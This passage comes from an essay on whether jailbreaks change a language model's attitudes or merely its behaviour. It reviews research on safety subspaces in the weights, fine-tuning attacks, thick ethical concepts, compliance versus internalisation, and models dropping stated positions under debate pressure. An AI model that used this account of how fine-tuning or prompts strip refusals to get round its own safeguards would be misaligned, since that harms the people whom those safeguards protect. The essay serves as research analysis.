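This makes it harder to separate evaluation from harm judgement. A model probably uses some of the same heads to judge that a burglary leaves its victim worse off as it does to judge that burglary is wrong. Changing those heads to make burglary seem better could therefore also make it seem less bad for the victim. Later processing could still separate the two judgements, and Zhao and colleagues' harm direction might not depend on these heads at all. But it would be surprising if a change in evaluation had no effect on judgements of harm.

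### Safety and the rest of the weights

The evidence so far concerns hidden states. Fine-tuning changes weights, and researchers disagree over whether safety has its own subspace in the weights, a set of directions that training could change without affecting the rest of the model. If it does, a jailbreak by fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards and leave its abilities intact.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) assumes such a subspace exists. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of a model with it, and treats the difference as representing safety. When someone later fine-tunes the model, the method keeps only the part of the change that lies within this subspace, to try to preserve the model's safeguards.

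Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions in the difference between the two sets of weights and used them to split any later change, Δ, into two parts:

Δ = *P*Δ + (*I* − *P*)Δ

The first part lies inside the supposed safety subspace, and the second is at right angles to it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers. When they kept only the part of the change inside the subspace, the maths training improved the models' maths more than keeping an equally large part in random directions did. The harmful training also made the models more harmful. The subspace seems to contain directions in which training has a strong effect, whatever it teaches.

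They next trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, this raised accuracy on maths problems from 61% to 73%, and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harmful part of the change had been in the safety subspace, deleting that subspace should have removed the added harmfulness and kept the gain in accuracy. In the models tested, harmfulness and accuracy fell together.

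Any other safety subspace should have shown up as an overlap between the changes from safety training and those from harmful training, since the two have opposite effects on the same behaviour. Yet in models trained specifically for safety, the changes from that training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from harmful training. The models' hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes had less in common with each other than with the hidden states for maths prompts.

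This last result doesn't contradict the research on harm and refusal directions. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dimensions that account for most of the activity in the hidden states. Harmful and harmless prompts could share nearly all of these dimensions and still differ consistently along one direction that accounts for little of the activity. A researcher could then tell accurately from the hidden states whether a prompt is harmful, even though harmful prompts don't use a large separate set of dimensions.

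In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about weights. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change to each weight matrix to a few directions. They measured the similarity between the main directions of each change and those of the original weights, where 0 means they are at right angles. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

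The models' behaviour differed as well. The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B after refusal training on safety examples alone.

| | Jailbreak success rate | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 18.3% | 54.5% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% |
| After LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% |

The 9.3% score on MMLU probably doesn't mean that the model forgot most of what it knew, because guessing among the four options for each question would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions, so many of the lost points may be refusals or other failures to choose an option.

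The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues mainly compared different kinds of training, whereas Mou and colleagues compared safety training with the original weights. Safety training could be at right angles to the original weights and still overlap with maths training. Mou and colleagues also looked at only the eight strongest directions in each matrix, although a model's knowledge surely involves many more. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The higher similarity they found for LoRA training on finance and code suggests that safety is somewhat special, but not that it is isolated.

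Later research also supports some concentration. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different examples of refusal push a model's weights in almost the same few directions, so one well-chosen example can stand in for a large set. This makes refusal training simple but not necessarily separate, because other kinds of training could use the same directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers a possible reconciliation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It argues mathematically that researchers can recover a safety subspace as precisely as they like from these features, but that some error always remains if they look for it in the original hidden states. The argument relies on assumptions about how models combine features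 that may not hold for real models.

None of this research measured attitudes. "Safety" here covers whatever makes a model's answers less harmful, which could include refusal, harm judgement and evaluation. But if even this broad category has no subspace of its own after ordinary fine-tuning, evaluation probably doesn't have one either.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Whether evaluation can be separated from meaning depends on how models happen to store the two. For some concepts, it may also depend on what the words mean. Calling an act cruel describes it as causing suffering and, it seems, also criticises it. Philosophers call concepts like "cruel", "selfish", "rude" and "courageous" thick, in contrast to thin concepts like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate an act but hardly describe it.

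The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out two main views of how thick concepts work. Separabilists, such as R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, hold that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which people can at least in principle separate. On this view, "cruel" might mean something like "causes suffering deliberately or with indifference, and is bad for that reason". Inseparabilists, such as Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam, think the description and evaluation are fused, so no such analysis is possible.

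Hare argued that people can use a thick word neutrally. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual displays can still call one "lewd" in a sarcastic tone and be understood. If the criticism were essential to the description, this person would have to accept the criticism or deny that the display was overtly sexual.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from John McDowell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains it with the word "chaste". Suppose an outsider doesn't understand why a community values chastity and can't imagine valuing it. If the word's descriptive part settled what it applied to, the outsider could learn that part and correctly predict which new cases the community would call chaste. McDowell thought this was impossible, because the cases have nothing in common that someone could recognise without grasping the point of the evaluation.

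Separabilists have a good reply, because they can accept that the description alone doesn't settle what a word applies to. Stephan Burton, for example, suggests that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Since not every instance of putting oneself first is bad, an outsider would need the evaluative part to apply the word correctly. The two parts would still be distinct, but changing the evaluation would change which acts counted as selfish.

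If evaluation helps determine what a word applies to, a model whose evaluation of cruelty had changed should classify some new cases differently. For instance, it might no longer count a harsh joke as cruel. Researchers could test this with a version of McDowell's outsider thought experiment, by steering a model's evaluation of cruelty and then asking it to classify unfamiliar acts. If it classified them exactly as before, that would be evidence that the description alone can determine what the word applies to.

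Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested how people use thick words. Their 779 participants read statements in which a speaker said something and then denied part of what it conveyed, and rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). One speaker called Amy rude but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about her. For comparison, some participants read a plain contradiction, in which the speaker called something a couch but denied saying that it was furniture. Others read a statement with no contradiction, in which the speaker said that Zoe ate some of the cookies but denied saying that she had left any.

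| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's definition ("couch") | 7.33 |
| Criticism in a negative word, applied to behaviour ("cruel", "rude") | 7.29 |
| Praise in a positive word, applied to behaviour ("honest", "generous") | 5.98 |
| Something usually implied ("some of the cookies") | 3.04 |

People treated the criticism in words like "cruel" almost as part of the definition. Praise was easier to take back, perhaps because people can think of cases where someone is too honest. The results count against the idea that listeners merely infer the evaluation from context, but they fit both inseparabilism and the versions of separabilism that include the evaluation in the word's meaning.

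Even if criticism is part of the meaning of "cruel", someone can understand the word and still favour cruelty, like the burglar who favours burglary but agrees that it harms people. A jailbroken model could in principle do the same, but it couldn't treat "cruel" as a neutral description and keep the word's ordinary meaning. A test that asks a model to define such words therefore measures some of its knowledge of evaluation as well as of facts.

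### Which separations survive

How far a jailbreak could change a model's attitude without changing anything else depends on what else a researcher checks. A model could probably come to evaluate lock-picking more favourably and still know that pins keep the cylinder from turning, because facts of that kind have little to do with value. Its associations between lock-picking and danger, respectability or kindness would probably shift, by amounts that depend on how much the directions for those concepts overlap with the good–bad direction. A more precise intervention would reduce these shifts.

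Other separations fail on the present evidence. The models that Liga and colleagues studied have no separate set of heads for moral judgements. After ordinary fine-tuning, safety doesn't occupy a part of the weights that training could change without affecting useful abilities. A complete account of the meaning of a word like "cruel" has to mention the evaluation. The belief that lock-picking is harmful is more like these cases than like the facts about pins, so a jailbreak that really changed a model's attitude would probably change that belief too.

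Spillover could therefore help show whether a jailbreak has changed an attitude. Researchers could first steer the original model towards good and measure how much its other ratings of lock-picking change. If the jailbreak makes the model evaluate lock-picking more favourably, those ratings should shift in roughly the same proportions. In a model like Qwen2.5-7B, even the rating of the grammar in a sentence about burglary might rise. If the jailbreak only stops the model from refusing, the ratings should stay the same.

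## Other explanations of the same behaviour

If a jailbreak leaves a model's ratings of lock-picking unchanged, something other than a new attitude must have made the model start helping. Similarly, a locksmith who begins opening doors for burglars may have come to approve of burglary, but a gang may also have threatened her, or she may have joined a firm where everyone does it. She may say she approves and still feel uneasy, or she may be acting in a film. Psychologists have studied similar cases, and each suggests a different explanation of jailbroken models.

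### Going along without agreeing

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, studied when people who go along with others also come to agree with them. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an early experiment in which he had seventh-grade students hear a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then write essays on the subject. He strongly encouraged some students to support the message and promised them a reward, and gave others more freedom. The first group's essays agreed with the message more, but questionnaires showed that the second group's attitudes had changed more.

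Kelman later distinguished three ways people accept influence. In compliance, they go along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. In identification, they go along because of a relationship or role that matters to how they see themselves. In internalisation, they adopt the new behaviour because it fits their own values.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested whether these changes show up in different circumstances. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about school segregation and then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker could check their answers to the first. During the second, the speaker was on their minds but couldn't check their answers, and during the third, the speaker was neither on their minds nor able to check. In the control interview, the speaker had no particular power, appeal or expertise.

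| What gave the speaker influence | Process | When the students' opinions showed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Control over rewards and punishments | Compliance | Only when the speaker could check |
| Attractiveness | Identification | Whenever the speaker was on their minds |
| Credibility | Internalisation | On all three questionnaires |

If jailbroken models merely comply, the jailbreak changes their behaviour but not their evaluations. A model would help open the neighbour's door but still class the request as harmful and rate lock-picking as it did before the jailbreak. This explanation fits the models in which Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal largely intact.

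It is hard to give a model the equivalent of a private questionnaire, since all its answers go to somebody. The closest equivalent is probably a new conversation in which nobody has asked for anything harmful. But a fine-tuned model keeps its altered weights in a new conversation, so the influence is still present, whereas for Kelman's students it had gone.

The model's refusals before the jailbreak might also have been compliance. Refusal training often rewards refusals, and rewards produce compliance in people. If the model learned to refuse without coming to evaluate lock-picking unfavourably, the jailbreak had no unfavourable attitude to change. Researchers could check this by comparing the original chat model's ratings of lock-picking with the base model's. If refusal training lowered the ratings, it did more than produce compliance.

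### A different idea of what is expected

Icek Ajzen, who developed expectancy-value theory with Martin Fishbein, later extended it into the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, what a person intends to do depends on their attitude to doing it (*A*), what they think other people expect of them (*N*, for norm) and how much control they think they have (*C*). A simple version adds these up, with a weight for each:

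*I* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*N* + *w*₃*C*

Suppose a locksmith's apprentice dislikes opening doors for people who can't prove they live there (−2 on a scale from −3 to +3). He thinks his boss would strongly object (*N* = −3), and he is sure he could do it (+3). If the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, his intention is −0.6 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −2.1, so he refuses. Then a new boss takes over who expects him to open any door. *N* becomes +3, his intention rises to +1.5, and he opens the door, though he dislikes it as much as before.

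A jailbreak might change what a model represents as expected of it. This is hard to distinguish from mere compliance, because the model's evaluations and harm judgements stay the same in both cases. Asking the model whether it ought to refuse should reveal the difference. It should answer no if the jailbreak has changed this representation, but if it is merely complying, it should answer yes and then help anyway.

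Kabir and Tiganj's tests included a question like this. Some models kept their stated judgements, which fits compliance. The models whose judgements collapsed fit a changed norm less well than they seem to, because their answers about harm collapsed too, which a new norm wouldn't explain. The question may also have been too general. An apprentice can know that most locksmiths would ask for proof of address and still think that his own boss doesn't want him to ask. It would be better to ask what the model should do in this particular conversation.

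Ajzen's theory also shows that the attitude account of jailbreaks is ambiguous about what the attitude is towards. In his formula it is towards a behaviour, such as opening a stranger's door, whereas *TrojanPraise* describes a changed attitude towards a concept. Many hobbyists love lock-picking but would hate to help a burglar. Similarly, a jailbroken model could have come to favour helping people pick locks without changing its view of lock-picking, and ratings of lock-picking would not reveal the change.

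### An old attitude beneath a new one

In 2000, Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it. The person then has dual attitudes, two evaluations of the same thing. The implicit one is automatic, while the explicit one takes some mental capacity to retrieve. For example, a woman who grew up thinking tattoos were disreputable may still recoil slightly from a tattooed stranger when she is tired, even though she decided years ago that tattoos are fine.

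If jailbreaks work this way, a jailbroken model should rate lock-picking more favourably when someone asks directly, but indirect tests should still reveal the old evaluation.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap between direct and indirect tests of social bias. GPT-4 did well when the test was obvious. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office". They scored the answers from −1 to 1:

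*B* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

Here *p*₁ is the share of the home and family words that the model assigns to Julia, and *p*₂ is the share of the work words that it assigns to Ben. If the model splits both sets of words evenly, *B* is 0. If it assigns six of the seven home and family words to Julia and five of the seven work words to Ben, *B* is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57.

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The models' decisions were biased too. Most models suggested that Ben should lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. When GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, each one-point rise in *B* multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But writing out its associations first may have influenced GPT-4's decisions.

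Bai and colleagues warn against equating their test with the human one, which relies on reaction times. Some evidence also suggests that the gap doesn't come from an old attitude surviving under a new one. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model with 70 billion weights before and after post-training.

| | Agrees with stereotypes about "black" when asked directly | Links "black" with negative things in an association test |
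|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After post-training | 8.1% | 91.4% |
| Unbiased model | About 0% | About 50% |

If the old attitude had simply survived, the association score should have stayed near 64%, but it rose. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that post-training makes the model more likely to represent "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so whatever normally suppresses racist answers isn't triggered. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score fell to 38.5%. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the hidden states for the two words with states from a prompt that was clearly about race, and the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

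If this explanation is right, the direct test measures how the model evaluates a group of people, and the indirect test mostly measures how it evaluates a colour. Dual attitudes are two evaluations of the same object, so these results wouldn't be an example of them. An indirect test of lock-picking could go wrong in the same way if the model took "pick" to mean a guitar pick.

If a model has dual attitudes, its explicit attitude should also guide its answers more often when it has more opportunity to think. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on models with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, average bias across 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude but hardly changed in Gemini or Llama. Average bias was 0.41 in one OpenAI model and 0.13 in another that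 reasons by default.

The falls in the first two fit the prediction, but Apsel and Jones found no such reduction for words unconnected with social groups. People rate "cause" as neutral, for instance, but associate it with bad things because it often appears near words like "damage". If reasoning generally allowed explicit attitudes to override associations, it should have weakened these too. Perhaps the models that improved had recognised a test of stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked how it might be wrong, so models can sometimes recognise such a test after the fact, though GPT-4 mostly failed to do so when Bai's group asked it to check its own answers.

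For jailbroken models, it also matters which evaluation is older. Refusal training comes after pre-training, so it may itself have added a new attitude on top of an older one. A jailbreak that removed the newer attitude would make the model's direct answers more like the base model's, while one that added a third attitude could make them more favourable than the base model's. Researchers could run the word test on the base, refusal-trained and jailbroken models, with "lock-picking" and "gardening" in place of the names.

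### Speaking as someone else

Kelman's category of identification includes people who take on another person's role and try to be like that person, or even to be them. Something similar may happen in models. They learn from text by all kinds of writers, so they can continue either a burglar's memoir or a police manual. Refusal training may teach a model to write as a careful assistant, and a jailbreak may switch it to another character. If that character is a burglar, the model will describe the lock correctly and write as someone who knows that burglary hurts people but approves of it.

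If a jailbreak works by getting the model to play a character, it isn't obvious whether the model's own attitude has changed. An actor who praises burglary on stage keeps his own opinion of it and can state it after the play. But a model may have no opinions apart from those of the characters it writes. If so, when it takes on a character with a new attitude, its own attitude changes too, and the character and attitude explanations differ only in how much else changes. A burglar has views about the police, prison and insurance companies, whereas someone who has only come to like lock-picking may have the same views on these as before.

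Kim and colleagues found that suppressing refusal changed models' opinions on subjects ranging from chatbots to God, which looks more like a new character than a new attitude to one thing. That character need not be a villain, because Betley and colleagues reported a double dissociation in which villainy and compliance can each occur without the other. It could instead be an obliging assistant who helps anyone with anything.

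A weakness of this account is that a researcher can invent a character to fit almost any set of answers. It would be more convincing if the researcher chose the character before seeing the jailbroken model's answers. They could ask the original model to play an obliging assistant, record its answers to 500 questions on unrelated subjects, and check whether the jailbroken model's answers are closer to these than to the original model's usual answers.

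### What each account predicts

The table lists what each account predicts for a model jailbroken by fine-tuning. The last column would be less useful for a model jailbroken by a prompt, since every account predicts that a prompt's effects end with the conversation.

| Account | Stated evaluation of lock-picking | Harm judgement | Definitions | Spread to related concepts | Persistence across contexts |
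|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attitude | More favourable | Probably somewhat weaker | Same | Similar activities also rated better | Appears in most contexts |
| Compliance | Same | Same | Same | None | Helps when there is pressure to; evaluation never changes |
| Changed norm | Same | Same | Same | None in ratings, but the model helps with whatever the norm allows | Ends if the context restores the old norm |
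| Dual attitudes | More favourable in direct answers only | Same | Same | Similar activities rated better in direct answers only | Old evaluation returns in quick or indirect tests |
| New character | Whatever the character thinks | Same, unless the character is naive | Same, unless the character is ignorant | Unrelated opinions change too | Lasts while the context suits the character |

Models' own ratings of the activities they had started helping with would be the most useful evidence for telling these explanations apart. That evidence seems to be missing, because the studies of changed opinions didn't collect such ratings.

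The evidence in the harm judgement column is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal survived fine-tuning and some jailbreak prompts, while *HARC* found that other prompts suppress it.

Definitions are the best-tested column and the least useful, since all five accounts predict that they normally stay the same.

Kim and colleagues' evidence on how the behaviour spreads supports a new character over a single new attitude, but a general tendency to agree would explain it about as well as a new character would.

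Kabir and Tiganj found that telling Qwen models to reflect on safety could restore their refusals, which fits compliance or a changed norm. Nobody seems to have tested whether a changed evaluation persists from one context to another.

The prompts that suppress the harm signal don't fit any row well and are more like tricks. Suppose a burglar convinces a locksmith that he lives in a house, and she opens the door for him. She has a false belief about the request, but her attitude, norms and character haven't changed, and she would be horrified to learn the truth.

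### Whether models have stable attitudes

Every row of the table relies on the assumption that a model has a usual evaluation of lock-picking, which the jailbreak either changes or doesn't. That assumption may be wrong. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that some models accept and others refuse. They had each model debate another for ten rounds, then asked the same questions again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, and 72.7% of the time when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information.

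In other tests, the models read long political texts or did their own research, and answered questions about political issues before and after.

| | Changed after debate | Changed after reading | Changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Geng and colleagues call these positions beliefs, but many of the political questions were about whether the model supported or opposed something, such as a ban on single-use plastics. Psychologists would usually call such support or opposition an attitude.

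The 54.7% figure is probably much higher than it would be for an average opinion. The researchers chose safety questions on which models disagreed, so many were probably borderline, and the opponent in each debate was trying to win. GPT-5's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 moved by an average of 29 points, which is large but less than a complete reversal. Its choice of what to do in a task changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated position.

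The cause of the changes is unclear. In a smaller test with ten political topics, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts. It still did so 90% of the time after Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But those 200 sentences on their own also produced changes 90% of the time, so either the framing or the information may be enough.

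Models also abandon factual answers under pressure, so this instability isn't limited to attitudes. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models to change their answers on general facts, medicine and social bias. The smallest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, made 82.5% of its changes at the first attempt. A model that gives up an opinion under pressure might still express it in a new conversation, as it might with a fact.

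Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found that a model can change its evaluation in response to its own writing. They asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin based on its broad knowledge. Its ratings moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

People do this too, especially if they think they chose which side to argue. A common explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion, which people can reduce by changing the opinion. To test whether choice also matters for GPT-4o, Lehr and colleagues ran a second study with 900 conversations. In some, they ordered it to write one kind of essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives its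 average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the neutral essay, the favourable one raised the rating by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice and by 1.24 when it did. The critical essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. The appearance of choice increased both effects by about a third. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain this. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

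Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a model's answers tend to follow the tone of the text already in the conversation. They found that a favourable or critical essay affected GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o had written it. They also note that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), reply that they had described only a mimicry of dissonance, and offer new data against the finding about authorship.

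The objection probably explains most of the shift. GPT-4o's ratings moved a great deal even when it had no choice, which is unusual in people, and Lehr and colleagues accept that the text of the essay may account for that movement. The objection less clearly explains the effect of choice. If the essays were equally favourable with and without a choice, their tone can't explain that effect, but the prompts offering a choice were also worded differently, and the wording alone may have mattered. Ratings after the neutral essay were also slightly higher when the prompt used that wording.

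The experiment also does not show an evaluation changing while beliefs stay the same. GPT-4o presumably still knew the arguments on both sides. But two of the four questions were about whether Putin was economically effective and whether he was short-sighted, and the answers to these are at least partly beliefs.

Defenders of the attitude account can reply that people's attitudes are unstable too. Small changes in the wording or order of questions affect the attitudes people report, and some psychologists think people construct their evaluations when asked, from whatever comes to mind. Others, such as Fazio, think people can retrieve stored ones. *Construction and retrieval of evaluative judgments* (2018) proposes that which of these happens depends on the strength of the attitude. A father knows he likes his daughter, but he may have to think about whether he likes the plan for a new bypass.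 On this view, a model whose opinions shift during a debate could still have attitudes, though perhaps mostly weak ones.

The reply makes it more reasonable to say that models have attitudes, but makes those attitudes less useful for explaining jailbreaks. If a model constructs its evaluation of lock-picking from the current conversation, a jailbreak prompt might make the evaluation more favourable and separately cause the model to help. The model would then have a new attitude, but that attitude wouldn't be why it helped. Only an experiment that changed the evaluation and left the rest of the prompt alone could show whether the evaluation caused the help.

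In one respect, a model's attitudes may be more stable than a person's. Someone who loses an argument about plastic cutlery may still hold a new opinion the next day. A model starts its next conversation with the same weights, and so the same tendencies, unless a memory feature carries over text from the last one. It may therefore be best to define a model's attitude as its average evaluation across many fresh conversations, and to treat any particular debate or essay as a temporary influence.

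Researchers could measure this average, and how much it varies, before they jailbreak the model. A single rating of 5 out of 7 for lock-picking after the jailbreak would be a clear change if the original model gave between 2.5 and 3.5 in almost every conversation, but it would mean very little if the ratings already ranged from 1 to 6 depending on the previous message. The order of the ratings matters as well. If a friendly conversation raises the scores for gardening, lock-picking and burglary by a point each, the model has become more positive in general but still likes gardening best and burglary least.
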